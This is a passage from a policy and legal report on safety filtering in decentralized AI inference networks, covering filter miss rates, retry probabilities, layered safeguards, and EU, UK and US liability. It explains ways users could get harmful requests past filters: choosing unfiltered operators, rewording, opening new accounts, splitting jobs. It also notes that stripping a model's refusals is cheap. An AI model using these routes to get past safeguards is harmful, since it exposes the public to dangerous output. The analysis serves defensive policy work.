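The few operators without filters answer about half of the harmful requests that get through. On each try, a request has a 5% chance of reaching one of them and a 4.75% chance of getting past another operator's filter. An operator with no filter answers about 20 times as many harmful requests as an operator with one. Even if every existing filter were perfect, a user would still have a 40% chance of getting an answer at least once in ten tries.

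A 95% catch rate is a generous assumption. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ran four publicly available filters on texts from six existing safety tests. Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful texts, and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. If 95% of operators used a filter that missed 34.5%, the user would have a 38% chance of getting a harmful request through on the first try and a 99% chance over ten tries.

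The formula also treats each try as independent, which overstates how much resending the same request helps a user. When Hu reran the test on general-purpose models acting as filters, their decisions hardly changed. If all the filtering operators used the same filter and it always gave the same result, resending an identical request would only help the user find an operator without a filter, and the ten-try figure would fall from 64% to 43%. The original assumption fits better when people reword their requests, as they did on AI Horde.

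The formula also assumes that requests are assigned to operators at random. If users can choose their operator, they can go straight to one with no filter. If the gateway treats a refusal like an abandoned job and passes it to another operator, the user gets extra tries without resubmitting the request. A gateway that splits a request for four images into four jobs could also give the user four chances at once, raising the chance that a harmful request gets through on the first try from 10% to 34%. But the formula ignores refusals trained into the model, which would lower all these figures.

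### A blockchain that tried to filter

Ethereum, a large blockchain, has a similar structure. According to *Accountable Transaction Inclusion Lists* (2026), Ethereum picks one participant at random every 12 seconds to assemble the next block of transactions, and that participant can leave out any transaction. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. At the time, many participants got ready-made blocks through intermediaries called relays, and some relays promised to exclude transactions involving sanctioned addresses.

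*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that these relays at first supplied more than 80% of all relayed blocks. But *SoK* (2022), a study of the same market, found that the sanctioned transactions were mostly just delayed, with a median wait of 14.93 seconds compared with 8.87 seconds for other transactions. When one participant leaves out a transaction, it stays in the queue for the next, so Ethereum retries it automatically.

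A few seconds' delay would do little to protect anyone from a harmful AI answer. But an AI network has an advantage over Ethereum because its gateway can refuse a request before any operator receives it.

### Gateway filters and shared bans

The table compares several arrangements. It assumes that every filter catches 95% of harmful requests and that each try is a fresh chance.

| Arrangement | One try | Ten tries |
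|---|---|---|
| 95% of operators filter | 10% | 64% |
| One filter at the gateway | 5% | 40% |
| 95% of operators filter and share bans after the first block | 10% | 10% |
| The same, but the user can open ten accounts | 10% | 64% |
| A gateway filter and 95% of operators filter, with independent errors | 0.5% | 5% |

A gateway filter removes the problem of operators who don't filter, but it still makes mistakes, and a user who keeps rewording a request may get it through. Shared bans help more against repeated tries. If the first block closes the account everywhere, the user gets only one attempt. This doesn't work if new accounts are easy to get, because each one allows another attempt.

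The drawback of banning people after one block is again false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 100 of them has about a 62% chance of being banned. Banning only after three blocks cuts that to 7%, but it raises the chance that a harmful user gets an answer from 10% to 26%.

The Global Network Initiative's *Content Moderation, Human Rights Due Diligence, and Government Demands* (2025) describes a similar problem among online platforms that share usernames and other warning signs. Sharing widens coverage but raises the risk of misidentifying people, and small platforms have less capacity to review the material behind a warning. A volunteer operator would probably have even less capacity.

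### When two filters are better than one

A harmful request has to pass only one operator's filter to get through, but when filters are layered, as with AI Horde's gateway filter and image scan, it has to pass all of them. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss only 1%.

Errors are often not independent, because a request that confuses one filter may confuse another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for two filters that check the same input. With miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ and a correlation of *ρ* between their misses:

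share that both miss = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

For two filters that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% when *ρ* is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1. The second filter still helps unless it misses everything the first one misses. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards, multiplying the separate results made the stack look stronger than it was. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from the separate results.

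Buying filters from different companies may not make their errors independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Many filters are themselves language models, although filtering is a different task from answering exam questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that when AI judges' errors are positively correlated, using more judges can't increase the independent evidence beyond a certain limit.

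Operators' own filters have one clear advantage over a single gateway filter, which can fail for the whole network at once. If a faulty update switched off the gateway's filter and the network had no other, every harmful request would reach a model until someone noticed. If the same update switched off the filter at one of 100 operators, the user's chance of getting a harmful request through on each try would rise only from 9.75% to 10.7%.

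Ethereum had a failure of this kind after the Treasury added more addresses to its sanctions list on 8 November 2022. Flashbots, which ran the largest relay, updated its own list two days later. According to *SoK*, that relay was carrying nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks, so one outdated list affected most of the blockchain.

Operators' filters offer this protection only if they differ. If every operator who filters uses the default filter that comes with the network's software, one fault can disable them all, and the other operators will still have no filter. A network that can read its requests should therefore filter at the gateway and encourage operators to add different filters of their own.

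### Why some operators don't filter

One reason is that each party may expect another to filter. Suppose an application developer has a filter that would catch 90 of every 100 harmful requests, but believes the gateway already catches 90. The developer would then expect the filter to stop only nine more, which may not seem worth the cost and delay. If the gateway's owner reasons the same way about the developer, neither filters and all 100 get through.

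The parties could prevent this with a short conversation, but they may never have one. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) says that companies in an AI supply chain tend to keep knowledge of risks to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. It adds that some risks arise only when different companies' technologies interact.

Filtering also costs operators money, as a model's refusals can. An operator who earns a fee per job gets nothing for a refused request, and another operator may collect the fee instead. With the classifier from the earlier example, an operator would turn away about 1.1% of its jobs and also pay to run the filter. The loss is small, but the operator gets nothing in return unless the network rewards filtering or penalises its absence. In Ethereum's market, a company called bloXroute made the choice explicit by offering one relay named "Max profit" and another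 named "Regulated".

Operators in different countries may have to block different things. *Decentralised content moderation* (Kleppmann, 2021) describes the same situation on social networks such as Mastodon, where each server has an administrator who sets its rules and whose only power over other servers is to block them. If half of a network's operators live in countries that ban a certain kind of content, and only they filter it, a user who wants it has about an 89% chance of getting it within three tries. That is a serious gap if the content is sexual images of children, but not if it is political speech that some governments ban.

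Filters also go out of date at different times. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* reports that on 1 May 2023 the Flashbots list still lacked changes that the Treasury had made on 1 February. Flashbots had a professional team and an official list to copy. Volunteers who have to update a classifier themselves may take longer, and a user who keeps trying will eventually reach one whose classifier is out of date.

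### Nobody can recall a model or see every incident

If researchers discover that a popular open-weight model gives accurate help with a chemical weapon, its developer can't withdraw it, as the developer of a closed model could. On a decentralized network, the gateway can stop offering the model, or voters can stop paying for it, but operators keep their copies and can serve them through another gateway.

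Someone also has to notice the problem and trace it. Cobbe, Veale and Singh point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023) that when AI products depend on several companies' systems, a fault in one system can spread to every product that relies on it. Companies further along the chain may not know about the fault until the product behaves strangely, and may then struggle to find its source.

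Incident reports would help, but decentralized networks often have nobody to collect them. Each operator sees only scattered prompts, and the gateway can connect one user's blocked attempts only if operators tell it why they refused. Cobbe and colleagues note that companies in a supply chain may not know who they answer to, so they may not know which records to keep.

### The accountability horizon

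Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the limit of what each party can see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but little beyond that. Assessing a risk requires knowing both how the system works and how people use it, and often no single company knows both.

Each participant in a decentralized network may see only part of how a request is handled. An operator on AI Horde sees a prompt but not the user, and a Chutes customer may not know which company ran the model. According to *Position is Power* (2025), each organization in the chain that handles a request can add its own system prompt but can see only that one. A gateway could therefore add an instruction that weakens the application developer's safety rules without either of them realising.

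Cobbe and colleagues' account of causes fits decentralized networks less well. They write mainly about commercial chains that depend on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, where large providers can use their contracts to limit their own liability. Decentralized networks often hide information deliberately to protect users' privacy. Two remedies the paper discusses, tracking data between companies and checking customers' identities, would weaken that protection. Many networks also publish their code, so outsiders can learn more about how they work than about a closed service.

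### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson argued in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. He called this the problem of many hands. He rejected the usual solutions, which blame whoever is in charge or the whole group, and preferred to judge each person by what they caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

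Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, also rejects an excuse that an operator without a filter could easily make: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The excuse sounds plausible because, in the weakest-link calculation, if five of 100 operators don't filter and one of them starts, the user's chance of getting a harmful request through in ten tries falls only from 64% to 60%. Thompson rejects it because if it works for one of the five, it works for all of them, and the chance would fall to 40% if all five filtered.

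Ignorance is a better excuse, but only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An operator who could read prompts but never considered filtering them probably can't use it. The case is harder to judge for an operator on a confidential network, who has chosen to be unable to read prompts in order to protect users.

Thompson wrote about governments and other large organizations, where an investigator can usually establish who held which job. A network's operators may be unidentifiable, but their case is simpler in that a single machine usually produces each harmful answer, whereas dozens of officials may shape one policy.

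Neither idea explains the weakest-link result itself, which would hold even if every operator could see everything and accepted the blame. Thompson does suggest making particular people responsible for finding and correcting faults in a system's design. A company that runs a gateway could appoint someone itself, but a network with no company behind it would first have to agree on who can make the appointment.

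## What do EU and UK law require of application developers and node operators?

Neither the EU nor the UK has a law specifically for decentralized inference, so general rules on AI, online services and defective products apply. Those rules put most duties on whoever offers an AI product to the public, usually the application developer. They fit node operators poorly, because an operator runs the model without designing the product, choosing the users or supplying the answer under its own name.

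### Roles under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, assigns duties by role. It distinguishes a model, the trained component, from an AI system, the working product that contains it.

- The provider of an AI system develops it, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, even for free.
- A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, as a bank does when it answers customers with a chatbot. People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes aren't deployers.
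- The provider of a general-purpose AI model develops and supplies a model that can do many different tasks, such as Llama or Apertus.

The EU AI Act covers providers who place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people in the EU use the system's output.

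The heaviest duties apply to high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An application developer who took a general chat model from a network and sold it as a recruitment tool would be the provider of a high-risk system. Rebranding an ordinary chatbot doesn't trigger Article 25, but a developer who builds a chatbot and sells it under its own name is still a provider.

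The EU changed several of these rules in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, it took effect on 27 July. The regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A separate Digital Omnibus would amend other laws, including the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), but Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that it still had to go through the legislative process.

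The new regulation also rewrote the rule on suppliers. The provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or service for it must agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. Once this rule applies, it may keep high-risk products off some networks, because a developer can't easily sign an agreement with an anonymous operator, and Gonka has no company that could sign for the whole network.

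### A duty to prevent sexual images

The AI Act has no general duty to filter harmful requests. The closest provisions are two bans that the omnibus added to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, with effect from 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and the other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

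A provider breaks these bans if it designs a system to produce such material. It also breaks them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The regulation's introductory text gives examples of safeguards, including refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, but doesn't require any particular one. Providers that keep control of a system, for instance through a web interface, could also track and report misuse.

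A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to make such material deliberately, not by producing it by accident. Providers risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but for small companies the limit is the lower figure. A small developer with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

AI Horde's text filter and image scan both resemble the safeguards on the EU's list, but they target only child abuse material. If that is still true, the network has a much weaker case that it complies with the ban on fake intimate images of real adults. AI Horde could argue that a volunteer project isn't a commercial activity, so it hasn't placed a product on the market under the Act. But the Act also covers systems that people put into service without selling them.

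The bans don't cover text, so the AI Act doesn't specifically require the provider of an ordinary chatbot to block a request for help with a nerve agent. The developers that train the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which can include help with weapons, but that duty doesn't apply to the networks that run the models.

### The developer, the gateway and the operator

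The application developer is usually the easiest party to classify. Its product has a name, an interface and users, so it is the provider of an AI system even if it never trained a model or owned a graphics processor. Since August 2026 it has had to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, unless that is obvious. Providers must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The omnibus gave systems already on the market in August until 2 December to comply with this marking rule.

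The Act doesn't mention gateways, and a gateway's role depends on what it sells. If it offers people in the EU a chat page or an image generator under its own name, it is probably a provider too. If it only passes requests between applications and operators, it looks more like a supplier to the developer, and most of the Act's duties for suppliers apply only to high-risk systems. A gateway that sells access to models through a programming interface falls somewhere between these two cases.

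The node operator is the hardest to classify. It doesn't offer a product under its own name, which suggests that it isn't a provider. It might be a deployer, since it runs the model on a machine it controls, but it does so for someone else's purposes. Even if it is a deployer, an operator that never learns what users request can hardly be using the system for the purpose of making banned images.

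Altering a model can change an operator's legal role. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so an operator could disable the model's main built-in safeguard without taking on a model provider's duties. The threshold is therefore a poor guide to how a change affects safety. But an operator who adapts an image model to undress people and offers it in the EU could be the provider of a banned system, regardless of how much computing power the change took.

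### What the open-source exemptions leave out

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans in Article 5 or the transparency rules. An open-source image application therefore still needs safeguards against fake intimate images.

A separate exemption applies to developers who publish a model's parameters and architecture under an open licence and don't charge for it. They can skip some technical documentation and don't have to prepare information for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk get no exemption. The exemption doesn't protect operators or application developers, so a company that sells a closed application can't use the model's open licence to avoid a provider's duties.

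### Shields for carrying other people's content

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, protects three kinds of service from liability for illegal content that their users supply.

| Shield | What it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Mere conduit | Carrying a user's information across a network, as an internet provider does | The service doesn't start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or change the information |
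| Caching | Making temporary copies so that later transmission is more efficient | The service leaves the information unchanged and removes its copy promptly after learning that the original has gone |
| Hosting | Storing a user's information, as a social network does | The service doesn't know about the illegal content, or removes it promptly after finding out |

A node operator will struggle to fit any of these descriptions. Each shield covers only information provided by someone using the service, and although the user provides the prompt, the model produces the answer. The operator could argue that its machine works automatically and that the user caused the result. That argument is strongest when a user pastes in an illegal text and asks the model to correct the spelling, and weak when a short question produces a page of new instructions.

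A gateway has a better case, because it receives the finished answer from someone else. If an operator counts as a user of the gateway's service, the answer is information that a user provided. But a mere conduit can't choose who receives what it carries, and a gateway normally chooses which operator gets each request. A service that stores finished images until users collect them could more plausibly claim the hosting shield, at least until someone tells it about an illegal image.

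The DSA also forbids EU countries from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor what they carry or store. A gateway that qualifies as an intermediary could use this rule to resist an order to read every prompt, but an application developer probably can't use it to avoid checking its own model's answers. An intermediary doesn't lose its liability protection by filtering voluntarily, as long as it acts in good faith and diligently.

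### The Munich ruling

In May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), decided whether a company can use these protections for what its own AI writes. The case concerned Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. When people searched for a German publisher's name together with the word for "scam", which Google's search box suggested, the overview described the publisher as known for dishonest practices. It had confused both the publisher and a related company with unrelated businesses.

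The court held that the overviews were Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and was the only party that could influence its algorithms. Google therefore couldn't claim the hosting shield. Google argued that users could check the links, but the court replied that the overviews were complete statements that readers had no particular reason to check.

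The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports Google's response that the overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web. That describes a good summary fairly well, but it doesn't explain the invented claims. The court also noted that the linked websites had never made those claims, so the publishers couldn't have sued those sites. Likewise, if a chatbot on a decentralized network made up an accusation, there would be no earlier author to sue.

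The ruling is only an interim injunction from a lower court, and *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* reports that Google planned to appeal. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, but it awarded no damages. German law doesn't require proof of fault for an injunction like this. The publishers had warned Google before they sued, and the court left open whether Google's duty to check a particular statement began only with that warning.

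The harder problem is that a decentralized network divides the jobs that Google did alone. The court emphasized who offers the AI, which suggests that the application developer is responsible. It also emphasized influence over the algorithms, which could make whoever chose or altered the model responsible. A node operator who only runs the agreed model is much less like Google.

That operator could still face a court order in Germany, where courts can also issue orders against people who knowingly contribute to a violation and had the legal means to prevent it. A warning that a particular model keeps defaming someone might be enough to require an operator to act. On a confidential network, though, the operator couldn't tell which requests concerned that person and might have to stop serving the model.

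### Compensation for defective software

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, which didn't mention software.

The directive treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or in the cloud. The application developer is the manufacturer of the application. A model, or an online service that the application needs to work, can be a component. If a defect in the component caused the harm, its manufacturer may also be liable. An operator who secretly swapped the model might count as a manufacturer too, because the directive gives that status to anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's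 control and then supplies it.

Free and open-source software is exempt if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, so the exemption probably covers software that volunteers write for AI Horde. But if a company builds the volunteers' code into a paid application and the code is defective, an injured person can sue the company. The exemption is less certain for a business that releases a free model to support its other products, or that collects users' data in return.

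Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The Munich publishers couldn't have used it to claim for damage to their reputation. The directive also doesn't treat information itself as a product, so someone harmed by a chatbot's advice would do better to argue that the software was unsafe because it lacked a reasonable filter than to argue that the text was a defective product.

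If the manufacturer is outside the EU, it remains liable, but the injured person can also look for someone closer:

1. The company that imported the product into the EU, or the manufacturer's authorised representative there.
2. If neither exists, a company in the EU that handles storage, packaging or delivery for the manufacturer. Online AI services rarely have one.
3. If the injured person can't identify any of these businesses in the EU, a distributor that fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked.
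4. An online marketplace that also fails to name one, if it presented the product in a way that led an average consumer to think the marketplace or a trader under its control was selling it.

For a phone application, the last two possibilities might include an app store. If nobody on the list can pay, EU countries may compensate victims from a public scheme, but the directive doesn't require them to set one up.

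### The UK's new offence and the Online Safety Act

UK law targets AI tools for making child abuse images more directly. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply something "made or adapted" for creating such images. The offence covers programs, electronic files and online services, so it could apply to both a downloaded model and a website that runs one. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence also applies to UK nationals and UK companies that act abroad, and directors or managers who consent to a company's offence are guilty too.

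The offence isn't yet in force, according to the UK's official legislation website, which still marks section 72 as "prospective". Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, most of the Act starts on dates that ministers choose. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only certain provisions began on 29 June.

The offence probably does not cover an ordinary image model, because nobody made it for this purpose, even if people can misuse it. It would cover a version retrained on abuse images. An operator who had that version would need to prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. That defence could help an operator whose machine downloads models automatically, but it would be hard to use after a complaint or if the model had a name that made its nature obvious.

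The Act exempts internet services when they carry, temporarily copy or store a user's information, which closely matches the DSA's shields. A storage service keeps its exemption only if it didn't know about the tool when a user uploaded it and removes the tool promptly after finding out. Chutes lets customers deploy their own models, so it could plausibly use this exemption for the stored file. The exemption less clearly covers running the model for other people, which goes beyond storage. An operator who picked and downloaded the model would have an even weaker claim, because no user supplied it.

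The UK is also creating separate offences for tools that make fake intimate images of adults. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that these offences apply to individuals and companies. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), published in October, gives police guidance on the intimate-image offences.

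The Online Safety Act 2023 regulates services rather than tools, and it wasn't written with chatbots in mind. It applies to a chatbot in three main situations. The first is when users can share generated content, or chatbots they have made, with other users. The second is when the chatbot searches several websites or databases. The third is when the service publishes its own pornographic images, video or audio, in which case it must use effective age checks to keep children out. A chatbot that only talks privately with one person in text, without searching the web, can fall outside all three.

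That gap affects many people. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that children use chatbots more than adults, about two-thirds of whom use them. The government announced in February 2026 that it would bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content, but the older categories still apply until that change takes effect. Social networks fall under the Act more easily. Ofcom, the regulator, opened an investigation into X in January after people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, and published an update in October (Ofcom, 2026).

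When users share content on a service, the Online Safety Act treats whoever controls access to the service as its provider. That definition fits an application developer or a gateway with user accounts much better than a node operator, who can't admit or ban anyone. A UK operator on a network like AI Horde would therefore have few duties under this Act, but could still commit the image-generator offence once it takes effect.

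### One image, four countries

Suppose an Estonian company releases an image application in mid-December 2026. A user in Germany gives it a photograph of a colleague in Munich and gets back a realistic nude image, which the user posts online. The request goes through a gateway company in Delaware to an operator in Singapore, who runs an unmodified open-weight model. The model has no effective refusals, and nobody filters the request.

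The user is responsible under German criminal and civil law. The AI Act's ban on use doesn't apply to the user, because someone acting for personal reasons isn't a deployer.

The Estonian developer is the application's provider. If such images were a foreseeable result and the application had no reasonable safeguards, supplying it broke the new ban, and regulators could fine the company. It is no defence that the image came from a machine in Singapore. The colleague could also ask a German court to stop the application from producing more images. In the Google case, the Munich court accepted jurisdiction because the publishers had their main interests there, and it applied German law because the harm occurred in Germany. The colleague could rely on the same two rules against the developer and, as an individual, may also have claims under the GDPR that the publishers did not.

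Compensation under the new product liability rules is less certain. The application came out after 9 December, and because its manufacturer is in the EU, the colleague wouldn't need to look for an importer or distributor. But the colleague would have to show that they suffered medically recognised psychological harm and that the missing safeguards made the software defective. The developer couldn't reduce what it owes just because the user's misconduct also contributed to the harm.

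The Delaware gateway may have broken the ban itself if it also offers an image generator to Europeans under its own name. If it only routed the developer's request, it could claim to be an intermediary, although it chose the operator. Either way, the colleague might need the gateway's records, because they may be the only way to find out which machine produced the image.

The Singapore operator probably isn't a provider and did not aim to make such images. A German court might still order the operator to stop serving the model once the operator has received a specific warning, but someone would first have to identify the operator, who may have given the network only a wallet address.

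The colleague could enforce a German judgment in Estonia without a new trial, because EU countries recognise one another's civil judgments. In Delaware and Singapore, the colleague would have to ask local courts to recognise the judgment, and foreign courts enforce orders to pay money more readily than orders to stop doing something. The Estonian developer is therefore the most practical company to sue. Its contract with the gateway determines whether it can recover any of the cost from the gateway.

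## What does US law require of application developers and node operators?

US federal law has no general requirement to filter AI requests. Application developers and node operators mainly face lawsuits from injured people and narrower duties covering child abuse material and intimate images. Their liability depends largely on who wrote the harmful answer and what each party knew about it.

### Section 230 and who wrote the answer

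Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that someone else supplied. As Reason explains, if someone defames another person on Facebook, the writer of the post is responsible and Meta isn't. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes or content that the service helped create. Under the statute, anyone responsible even "in part" for creating or developing content counts as a provider of it.

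It is unclear whether a model's answer counts as someone else's content. An expert quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that Section 230 "almost certainly" doesn't protect AI-generated content, but added that no court had settled the point. In August 2026, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still described Section 230's application to generative AI features as a question courts hadn't decided before.

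The closest ruling is *Bouck v. Meta*, from a federal trial court in California. Investors who lost money in a stock scam sued Meta over the scam's Facebook ads, claiming that Meta's AI tool had generated some of the false text and images. The law professor Eric Goldman (2026) recounts in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* that the judge refused in March to dismiss the case under Section 230. The scammers had supplied the idea, but the judge considered the resulting language "still the creation of Meta". The same day, the judge dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which people whose likenesses scammers had used in fake endorsements complained that Meta's algorithms had amplified the ads. In June, the judge also dismissed *Bouck* because federal securities law barred its claims.

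Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, disagree with the March ruling. They argue that a generative tool is neutral because its output depends on what the user enters, and it works the same way whether or not the user has an unlawful purpose. As with the EU's shields, that argument is stronger when a user dictates a false claim than when a chatbot invents one.

The application developer has the harder case to make because it may shape the text by writing a system prompt, choosing the model and setting how freely it answers. If the system prompt tells the model to act as a doctor and the model recommends a dangerous dose, the developer can't easily claim that the advice came entirely from someone else.

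An operator that only runs the agreed model contributes no words of its own, so it could compare its machine to the neutral tools in *Suddeth*. But its machine generates the answer rather than passing on a finished one. *Bouck* doesn't resolve this, since Meta both designed the tool and ran it. An operator that adds hidden instructions or substitutes an uncensored model would be closer to Meta's position. A gateway that only relays finished answers has the best claim to protection, as it does under the EU's rules for intermediaries.

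Filtering should not cause anyone to lose this protection. Section 230 separately covers good-faith efforts to moderate objectionable content, and Crowell & Moring cite a 2024 case in which a court found that a website could use generative AI for moderation without losing its protection.

Even an operator who qualifies for Section 230 protection may find it expensive to use. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the law's main value was in ending weak cases early. A volunteer with one graphics card might not be able to afford as long a legal defence as a large company can.

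### What *Garcia* decided about chatbots

People harmed by chatbots have mostly sued for negligence and under product liability law, which can apply without proof of carelessness, as in the EU. The leading early decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the Character.AI app, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to the app's chatbots, died by suicide.

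The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, and the judge ruled on their request in May 2025. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks only whether they would justify a lawsuit. The judge let most of the claims continue and made two findings that matter for safety filters:

- The app counted as a product where the claims concerned its design, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of age checks and the fact that users couldn't exclude indecent content.
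- The defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

The first finding fits a missing filter well, because leaving one out is a choice about how the app works. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the distinction "illusory", since nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He also criticises the judge for declining to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. If a higher court treated it as speech, the US Constitution's First Amendment could protect developers from some of these claims.

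The two sides in *Garcia* agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury heard the evidence, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The companies also agreed in principle to settle several similar suits (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026). *Garcia* is therefore a guide to which claims can survive an early challenge, but it doesn't show that a developer would lose at trial.

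Other companies still dispute that they owe such a duty. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A node operator who receives anonymous, scattered prompts could make the same argument more convincingly.

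### Can a claim reach whoever supplied the computing power?

*Garcia* is also the best available guide for node operators, because the claims against Google partly concerned hardware. Google didn't make or distribute the app, but it supplied Character Technologies with cloud services and specialised processors. The judge allowed two kinds of claim against Google to proceed.

One theory treated Google as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into the product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed AI technology to the app's design and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's processors. The judge found this "considerable level of involvement" sufficient.

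The other claim was for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Carelessness about warning signs isn't enough, and neither are routine services that a business offers to everyone. The judge thought Google might have known of the danger from its own research on an earlier model. Its cloud services were also tailored to Character Technologies and available only to sophisticated customers.

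A typical node operator has done none of this. It runs the same model for every application, often without knowing which one sent the request, and takes no part in designing them. An operator that dedicates machines to one companion app and helps adapt the model for it would face a much greater risk of liability, especially after receiving complaints.

Goldman worries that the component ruling could make any company that offers a model for other people's products strictly liable for the results. The ruling probably doesn't go that far, because the judge relied on much closer involvement than offering a model. But the rule on defective components doesn't require close involvement, and a plaintiff could use it against whoever altered a model to remove its refusals, which on a decentralized network might be the operator.

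A negligence claim could apply to an ordinary operator more easily than either claim against Google, because it doesn't require actual knowledge. The plaintiff would still have to show that the operator could control the risk. An operator has some control if it can read prompts and has a suitable filter available. An operator that runs encrypted inference controls little beyond which models it offers.

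### Lawsuits over sexual images

A pending case in California tests how far up the supply chain a claim can go. In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexual images that someone had made from their photographs. The perpetrator hadn't used xAI's own chatbot, Grok. The complaint claimed that an unnamed app had relied on xAI's technology, and that xAI licensed it to app makers in an attempt to "outsource the liability" (Huo, 2026, *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material*).

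In July the plaintiffs added Stability AI, which develops the open-weight image model Stable Diffusion, to the suit. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that they now allege the app relied on Stability AI's tools. They argue that the company knew how to restrict its models, because it had filtered sexual content out of the training data for one version, and that it later loosened the restrictions after users objected. Stability AI denies that it neglects safety and says it has robust safeguards.

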